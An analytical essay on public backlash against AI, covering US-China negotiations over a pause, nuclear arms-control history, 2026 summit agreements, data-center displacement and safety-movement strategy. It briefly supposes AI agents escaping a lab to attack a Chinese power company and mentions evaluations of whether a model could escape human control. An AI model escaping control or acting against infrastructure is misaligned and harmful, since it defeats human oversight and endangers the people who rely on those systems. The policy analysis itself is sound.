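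Safety rules might not produce trust. Klaassen and McDonald attribute Chinese confidence largely to people's experience of digital payments, transport and health care improving their lives while incomes rose. They say Americans went through decades of hype and stagnant wages. By that reasoning, cheaper medicine or higher pay would raise trust in AI more than an independent audit that few people hear about. The rules could still help by preventing accidents that destroy trust.

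Trust also matters much less in some races than in others. A hospital gains little from an AI that its nurses refuse to use, but a lab training a secret military model needs only its own staff, enough compute and a government willing to pay. Widespread trust could help the United States outcompete China in health care and manufacturing without affecting which country reaches superintelligence first.

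## Public opinion and agreements between rival states

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would give the other an advantage, and the most common objection to a public backlash would be much weaker. Public opinion can help governments reach the agreement this would require, but it can also weaken the terms or prevent an agreement altogether.

### Bargaining at two tables

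Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables at once. A leader faces a foreign counterpart at one table and, at the other, the legislators, interest groups and voters at home who have to accept the result. Putnam called the set of deals these domestic groups would accept a "win-set". Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

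Robert Putnam's "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" opens with the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, some powerful officials already wanted the policy that foreign governments were demanding, but they needed that outside pressure to get it adopted.

A hypothetical negotiation over AI shows how voters can affect a deal. Suppose the United States and China agree in principle to limit the training of the most capable models, but are still negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's data centers. China's leaders would accept at most 12 inspections, and the American president would accept as few as four. If they split the difference, they settle on eight.

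| American voters | Fewest inspections the president can accept | Most that China accepts | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have no strong view | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Distrust China and would reject fewer than 10 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Want a pause on almost any terms | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Distrust China and would reject fewer than 15 | 15 | 12 | None |

American voters' distrust of China helps the president bargain because he can truthfully tell Xi, for example, that the Senate would reject a treaty allowing only nine inspections. But if voters demand more than China will ever concede, their distrust prevents any deal.

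Public opposition to AI makes a deal between the United States and China more likely, because the president would accept weaker terms. But Chinese negotiators can also see this opposition in American polls, and they have less reason to concede anything to a government that needs an agreement before the next election. Many Americans who want AI to slow down also support export controls against China, which have majority support in both parties, so it is hard to predict which way public opinion would push a negotiator.

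Domestic politics can also overturn a deal after leaders have signed it. A US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one that most voters want. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles in June 1979, but the Senate never approved it. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment instead of a treaty, but a successor can then drop it, as Donald Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. A Chinese leader who expects the next American president to cancel a pause has less reason to start one.

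### When a broken promise costs votes

James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could cancel nuclear deterrents, argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, because citizens dislike seeing their country humiliated. He called this political harm an audience cost. A leader who would face it has a reason to carry out the threat, so a rival should take the threat more seriously. Fearon suggested that democracies can send clearer signals in this way because their voters can remove a leader.

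The same reasoning could apply to promises of restraint. If a president announced a pause on television and then was caught breaking it, voters might punish the president's party, and Beijing could consider that risk when deciding whether to believe the announcement.

The evidence for audience costs is mixed. In survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the crisis. Jack Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that people also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, which is closer to breaking a pause, though they punish this less severely. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that voters care more about whether the policy worked. The historian Marc Trachtenberg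 examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them.

Voters' interest in results is a serious problem for AI agreements. A president who broke a pause and announced a cure for a major cancer might gain votes. Voters might also forgive a president who claimed that China had cheated first, whether or not it had.

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they do worry about unrest. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats also answer to a domestic audience, the party or military elites who could remove them. Foreigners find it much harder to see what those elites think than what American voters think, so a domestic audience adds less credibility to a Chinese promise than to an American one.

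### The campaign against nuclear tests in the air

Nuclear weapons provide the best test of these ideas, because the public twice demanded restraint from rivals who feared each other.

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, two and a half times what its designers predicted. Radioactive fallout hit people in the Marshall Islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. A 1957 Gallup poll found that 63 percent of Americans favored ending hydrogen bomb tests if every other country did the same. In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90,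 a radioactive product of the tests that settles in bones.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. The pause had no inspections to verify it, and it lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Two months later, an estimated 50,000 women in some 60 American cities joined a one-day protest called Women Strike for Peace.

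The three governments then tried to negotiate a ban on all tests but failed, largely because they could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a distant seismometer, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They lowered their demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviets would accept no more than three. In August 1963 the governments settled for banning tests in the air, underwater and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance, and both sides kept testing underground.

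Early mail to Congress ran about 15 to 1 against the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. President Kennedy encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for it, and by September polls put public support at around 80 percent. *The Ratification Premium* describes how dovish presidents can get around domestic constraints by making deals with other elites. Kennedy made such a deal with his generals, who wanted a vigorous program of underground tests and readiness to resume tests in the air. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

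Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, gives them much of the credit. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said that Women Strike for Peace, Pauling and the campaign group SANE did more to move the president toward the treaty than the government's arms control experts did. Norman Cousins, one of SANE's founders, also carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Trachtenberg treats the treaty as part of a settlement over Germany, since Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Other historians emphasize the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both leaders, and Kennedy's fear of a Chinese bomb.

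The protests help explain what the treaty covered. People were afraid of fallout in their children's milk, and the treaty ended most fallout but did little to limit the arms race. The protests can't explain the treaty's timing, because they had gone on for years without producing one.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union adopt a mutual, verifiable freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On June 12, 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament, and that year voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that held a statewide vote. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected it that October.

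About seven in 10 Americans supported a nuclear freeze with the Soviet Union in polls, but far fewer did when pollsters asked them to assume the Soviets could cheat undetected. President Reagan said a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. In 1984 he carried 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

The superpowers never adopted the freeze. But three years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, under which they destroyed 2,692 land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The treaty let each side send inspectors to the other's bases, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to five.

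Wittner credits the freeze movement and the huge protests in Western Europe with pushing Reagan to negotiate. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan changed course in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, because he had come to fear an accidental war. Others point out that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades, and some give Gorbachev most of the credit.

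NATO installed new American missiles in Europe in late 1983 despite protests. Supporters of Reagan's policy argue that if the protesters had stopped the deployment, he would have had nothing to trade for the Soviet missiles. The point about bargaining is fair, but Gorbachev had economic reasons to end the arms race and might have cut his missiles anyway. An AI treaty could face a similar problem if American opponents of data centers slowed the United States before negotiations began. Beijing might then see no reason to offer restraint in exchange for a slowdown that was already happening.

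### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, then let them lapse for two years. Shortly before the two countries' leaders met in September 2026, Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the governments had agreed to resume them. She also reported a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

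Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24. According to the White House text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries are establishing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.) Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

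Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could call Beijing and explain that it had not ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The channel also does not limit what either country builds. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, and both kept adding missiles for years afterwards.

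The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's official summary had one line on AI, about better communication, preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". The summary didn't mention weapons, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed on military uses of AI.

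Bessent's wording varied. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the other two might not, since a human could launch an operation and leave the rest to machines. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Thorbecke considers it the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation.

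This promise goes beyond the one that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither promise slows AI development. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, his administration had moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

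### Did the public bring them to the table?

There is little evidence that voters caused any of this. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks, which experts and executives shared with ordinary citizens. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) notes that public concern had been growing before the summit, but credits technology executives' remarks with helping to set the stage. The week of the summit, OpenAI called for secure channels for governments to share news of threats.

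In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) discusses American opposition to data centers at length, treating it as a handicap for the United States in the AI race. She concludes that neither the American nor the Chinese government intends to slow down.

The timing also gives little support to the case for public influence. The dialogue and the incident channel came six weeks before American voters backed limits on data centers in November. Trump went to Shenzhen 16 days after that vote and still argued against regulation. Public anger may have made it easier for him to talk about guardrails at all, but those voters were mostly angry about electricity, water and noise, which an agreement with Xi would not address.

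### A ban that ends when the public agrees

Some campaigners want to give the public a formal role in deciding when a pause would end. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Roussel and colleagues list the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signers. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also signed. A treaty would need similarly broad support to win 67 votes in the Senate.

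The second condition could make a national promise more believable. A government that wanted to resume development would first have to win over the public, which would take time and be visible abroad. The ban would also continue by default if people were divided or uninterested.

The Statement is one sentence long and doesn't define buy-in. A government could treat a bare majority in a favorable poll as enough, and pollsters can shift answers about AI substantially by changing the options. The Statement also doesn't specify whose public has to agree. If each country decided for itself, China might meet the condition immediately, because its citizens sound enthusiastic in polls and would find it hard to organize. American voters might hold out for years. Scientific consensus would then be the only requirement restraining both countries, so a treaty would need to specify which scientists count.

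The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a ban by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. This objection has less force against a mutual ban, if each side can tell whether the other is complying.

### What a popular demand can't provide

Fallout made the 1963 treaty fairly easy to check, because a bomb tested in the air released radioactive particles that other countries could collect. Training a model releases nothing similar. Analysts can estimate a large data center's power use from satellite images, but they can't tell whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Rendall and colleagues describe tests of AI systems as imprecise and often inaccurate, so inspectors could disagree about a model even if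 they could examine it directly.

In the worked example of two equal rivals, each side gets 0.5 if both pause, and a side that secretly races gets 0.615. If the other side catches it in time and starts racing too, the cheater gets only 0.275. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.615 − 0.34*q*, so keeping the pause is the better choice once *q* is above about 34 percent.

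Suppose that voters also punish a government that gets caught, lowering its payoff by 0.2. Cheating is then worth 0.615 − 0.54*q*, and the chance of detection needed to deter it falls to about 21 percent. Public anger can therefore partly make up for weak inspections, but if nobody can detect cheating, the size of the penalty makes no difference. Inspections could restrain even a government that did not fear its voters, because its rival would respond.

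These figures depend on the honest side being able to catch up after it discovers the cheating. If a few months' lead were decisive, as some people expect with self-improving AI, inspectors would have to detect cheating almost immediately.

A demand for a pause doesn't create trust either, and it can look suspicious from abroad. The United States is ahead, so a pause now would preserve its lead, much as Reagan thought a freeze would preserve a Soviet one. The warning from Yuyuan Tantian suggests that some people in Beijing already see safety talks this way. In the trust game, each side would pause only if it expected the other to. Millions of American protesters would give China some evidence about American intentions, but they would give Washington no evidence about China's.

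Chinese labs have recently begun to provide a little evidence of their own. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 that found only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer. Since then Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests, and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. In September the Chinese government added loss of control to the risks in its AI safety framework. Foreign researchers can check such reports against released models, but a pause would mostly need to cover unreleased models, for which they can't do this.

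People who want a pause could work on verification before any government agrees to one. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts between scientists influenced Soviet arms control policy. Researchers could similarly test ways of counting chips or checking training runs at a willing owner's data center, which would give negotiators tested methods to write into a treaty.

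## How backlash can redirect development without slowing it

Public opposition can cause displacement, in which an activity moves elsewhere or changes form instead of stopping. When Europeans rejected GM crops, farmers in the Americas grew them for European livestock. AI companies have more ways to adapt than those farmers had, though some of these are still only plans. Anyone judging whether opposition slows AI would therefore have to look for displaced work, as would anyone inspecting a pause.

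### Moving the data centers

On-site power generation is the most advanced form of this redirection. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, reports that xAI installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis, and that OpenAI and Oracle ordered large turbines for campuses in Texas. Companies do this mainly to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. It also weakens the complaint that data centers raise their neighbors' electricity bills, but it exposes those neighbors to exhaust fumes. Heatmap's *The Data Center Backlash Is Coming for Permitting Reform* (2026) cites Earthjustice's claim that 80 percent of the data centers planning their own power will rely on gas.

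Developers can avoid the need for town board approval by building on federal land, because local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own property. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) quotes a news report that officials are using such land partly to overcome local opposition. Most of these projects are still being planned. Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) describes one at a former uranium enrichment site in Paducah. The Department of Energy promises 600 permanent jobs there, or about one for every $167 million invested (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026).

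By July, the government had only chosen a company to negotiate a lease in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Federal plans can also shrink. The Energy Department promoted two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 2025, then declined the proposals it had requested, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

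Opponents are following the projects onto federal land. The Wilderness Society, a conservation group, now supports a moratorium on data centers on public lands, focusing on the roughly half a billion acres that the Interior Department manages. A moratorium on that land would not cover the Energy Department's site at Paducah.

Companies also build data centers abroad, mostly for reasons other than American opposition. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, before the backlash had grown large. Cheap energy, Gulf money and diplomacy better explain that decision. Abu Dhabi's residents have far less power to refuse a project than Americans do, but the US government can still limit chip exports.

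China has gone furthest in moving data centers offshore. Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* reports that a 24-megawatt data center on the seabed off Shanghai began full commercial operation in May 2026. It has about a fortieth of the capacity of a one-gigawatt campus. The American startup Panthalassa has raised $140 million for floating platforms that would draw power from waves and send answers by satellite. Satellite links are much better suited to answering customers' questions than to training frontier models. Microsoft found that servers on the seabed failed one-eighth as often as similar servers on land, but it ended the project anyway.

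Data centers in orbit are further off. As the midterm results came in, Musk wrote that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now", according to Heatmap's *The People Who Want Data Centers … in Space!* (2026). His company SpaceX hopes to eventually launch 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year. Google's first test, in October, was a refrigerator-sized satellite with four AI chips, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*.

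Forethought estimates that orbital data centers would cost the same as those on land if launches cost about $100 per kilogram, compared with roughly $1,500 now. It doubts that they will provide a meaningful share of compute before 2030, though they could account for much of the new capacity later in the 2030s. The first ones would probably run models for customers, because links between satellites are too slow for large training runs. Tokos (2026) notes in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* that SpaceX used the idea to promote its shares when it sold them to the public, which gave the company a reason to be optimistic.

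A cheaper option is to use existing buildings. After the elections, Nvidia turned toward retrofitting small facilities, according to *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (Hess, 2026). An existing building may already have zoning approval and a grid connection. Small sites can't host the largest training runs, but they can take on other work and free up capacity for training at larger sites. The earlier calculation assumed a lab with 6 gigawatts for customers and 4 for research and training. Moving 1 gigawatt of customers' work into small buildings would let the lab expand research and training by a quarter. The lab would need 100 buildings at 10 megawatts each, so the move could take a long time.

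### Internal models and military customers

A lab that expects a public backlash against a model can keep it for its own staff, since people can't object to a model they don't know about. The staff can still use it to write code, run experiments and train its successor. The lab then appears to have slowed down because it has released less. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, notes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety campaigners might mistake this for a win when it could be counterproductive.

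Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from misusing it and rivals from training on its answers. But it also prevents outsiders from finding its faults, and hidden progress makes it harder for competitors to trust each other. Labs already use unreleased models, and must do so at least during testing, but there is no good evidence that public opposition has made them hold models back for longer. Labs also rely on customers to pay for much of their compute, which limits how far they could go in withholding models.

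Armed forces are more dependable customers than the public. They buy through long contracts, keep many uses secret, and don't cancel because a company has become unpopular. Laws also tend to exempt them. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The labs began turning to military customers before the backlash. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and in mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each contract was worth less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so military sales on that scale couldn't replace civilian ones. They can also provoke opposition, as when some users boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal. If labs did shift toward military work, the public might see fewer AI products while the arms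 race between states sped up.

### Why the richest firms may benefit

Some of the cost of meeting public demands is the same for small and large companies. If lawyers, community payments and an independent power supply cost $1 billion a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half for one that earns $2 billion. *Big Tech's charm offensive to get data centres built* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies' efforts to win over towns have had mixed results, but a small lab could hardly afford to try. Laws can reduce large companies' advantage by exempting smaller ones, as California's SB 53 does with its main duties.

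Fewer racers could make the race safer, as they usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Two companies could also reach an agreement more easily than five.

But the model does not account for what the winner might do with its power. If only two labs remained and one behaved badly, governments and customers would have fewer alternatives, and each lab could lobby harder. Orbital computing could concentrate power even more, because Forethought thinks SpaceX, which also owns xAI, is the only company likely to make orbital computing cheap soon. Google already had to launch its test satellite on a SpaceX rocket. Concentration among American firms would also not change the number of Chinese labs.

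### When opponents and dangers don't match

A company could recycle its cooling water, quiet its fans, and pay for its own electricity, and still train a dangerous model in the same building. These changes would settle most complaints about data centers without reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

Local harms move people to act far more readily than distant ones. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. In February 2026 PauseAI held its biggest protest so far, with about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center, though signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a march.

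The mismatch matters most when companies offer a compromise, because residents who care about bills and noise have no reason to hold out for safety tests.

### Should safety campaigners build a mass movement?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want to recruit this angry public. Leicht argued against it in September 2025, for four main reasons.

His first concern is that useful safety policy keeps changing as the technology does, while large movements need fixed demands. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already have been out of date. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling.

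He also expects other causes to take over the movement. To attract enough people, it would have to appeal to fears about jobs, inequality or the environment, which are much more common than fears of losing control of AI. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that do little for safety.

The third danger is that organizing makes real public support look fake. Leicht thinks the Senate refused to block state AI laws partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety groups had visibly organized that opposition, the other side could have dismissed it. Finally, protesters' mistakes could discredit experts who share their funders. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell the two apart. Leicht prefers narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as young people, workers or artists.

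Transformer replies that the experts have already tried working without the public and haven't got what they wanted. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organize will shape the law. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, extinction ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so people worried about it may need allies to get it onto the agenda at all. Leicht concedes that insiders know far more about AI than everyone else does, and says he has no solution.

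Another reply, *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, warns safety advocates not to lecture opponents of data centers about their mistakes, because people hear such corrections as contempt even when the facts are right. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* questions whether striking screenwriters, data center neighbors and researchers could agree on a common aim.

The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. A large popular movement grew without much help from safety groups, and most of its victories concerned data centers, much as Leicht would expect. But Senator Sanders met two leading writers on extinction risk in February, and his bill in March made safety one of the conditions for ending a national halt to construction. The meeting may not have led to that condition, but the bill shows that one law can combine demands about safety and data centers. Since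 the backlash now exists, staying out of it would no longer prevent the problems Leicht feared. His warning about fake support still applies, because opponents of the backlash have already accused it of being fake.

### Accusing critics of helping China

Describing AI as a race with China makes it easier to portray local critics as helping the enemy. In *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Owen (2026) says that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party have "aggressively amplified" opponents of data centers. Senator Tom Cotton's office announced in June that he had asked the Justice Department to investigate (*Cotton to DOJ*, 2026).

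After hundreds of people protested against his planned data center in Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later admitted that he had none and now faces a defamation lawsuit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026).

There have been real Chinese influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans on X and posted comments and cartoons that blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, often with links to real news stories. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes an earlier case from 2022, in which covert Chinese accounts posed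 as Texans opposed to rare earth processing plants.

But none of the evidence shows that these operations changed many minds. OpenAI found that most of the posts got little or no engagement. This finding is more credible because OpenAI needs data centers and would benefit from blaming China. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) has a much stronger headline than its evidence supports. Of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts that X identified, about 200, or one in 1,000, had posted about data centers and energy.

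Alethea, a firm that tracks online threats, found Russian, Chinese and Iranian material about data centers but said it hadn't tried to measure the effect. Much of that material repeated accurate American journalism. A Clemson University researcher who tracks foreign campaigns said "we haven't found much" evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

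In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) reviews the main reports and considers China's effect negligible. He finds one or two places where fringe American groups, funded by a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, joined many angry locals in blocking a data center. In University of Pennsylvania surveys, opposition to a local data center rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and August, and accounts that hardly anyone read can't explain that rise. Researchers may have missed better-hidden operations, though, so the true effect is uncertain.

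Residents could still be right about their electricity bills even if an operation succeeded. The accusations could also make the race worse, because Americans will be less willing to trust Beijing in negotiations over a pause if they believe it is sabotaging their industry.

### Threats and violence

Within 48 hours of the April 2026 firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, police arrested two other people over a shooting there, then released them while the investigation continued. Transformer reports that the suspect in the firebombing was allegedly carrying a list of other AI executives' names and addresses. People in the industry and in safety groups condemned the firebombing, but many social media users cheered it.

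Research on earlier movements suggests that violence usually reduces support for a cause. In a 2020 study of American civil rights protests in the 1960s, Omar Wasow found that nonviolent protests moved nearby white voters toward the Democrats, while violent ones moved them toward the Republicans. The attacks on Altman's home did not visibly reduce opposition to data centers, which rose over the following months. But most of those opponents had nothing to do with the suspect, who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online group, so safety campaigners have more to lose. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new head of public engagement in a little over two weeks, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs.

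Town board members are easier to frighten than a chief executive with guards. Threats might make them reject a project or resign, regardless of what most residents wanted. Threats would also give companies a reason to ask state or federal officials to take over decisions about projects.

### How to tell displacement from a real slowdown

A canceled data center or a delayed model is poor evidence by itself that AI development has slowed, because the work may have continued elsewhere. Four measures would help distinguish a slowdown from a shift in where the work is done.

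| Measure | Real slowdown | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A lab's worldwide total grows more slowly | The total grows as before, but at different sites or with different power sources |
| Releases | New models come out less often and improve by the usual amount | New models come out less often, but each improves by more |
| Safety effort | Each model gets more testing time and staff | Spending on publicity and community grants rises, but testing doesn't |
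| Secrecy | Outside evaluators examine internal models early | Labs use models internally for longer before release, or do more classified work |

Suppose a lab releases four models a year, each three months of progress ahead of the last. After protests, it releases only two a year. If each is still three months ahead of the last, the lab has halved its speed. If each is now six months ahead, the lab is developing models as fast as before but releasing them half as often.

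Compute is the easiest of these to check, though an observer would need to count every site a lab uses, including those it rents abroad. Slower growth in compute wouldn't prove that opposition caused the slowdown, but comparing projects that faced organized opposition with similar ones that didn't would help show whether it did.

Secrecy is the hardest form of redirection to measure. The most useful figure would be how long a lab uses a model internally before releasing it to the public. The reports on internal models that SB 53 requires go only to the state, so the public would have to rely on outside evaluators, leaks or the lab's own statements for this figure.
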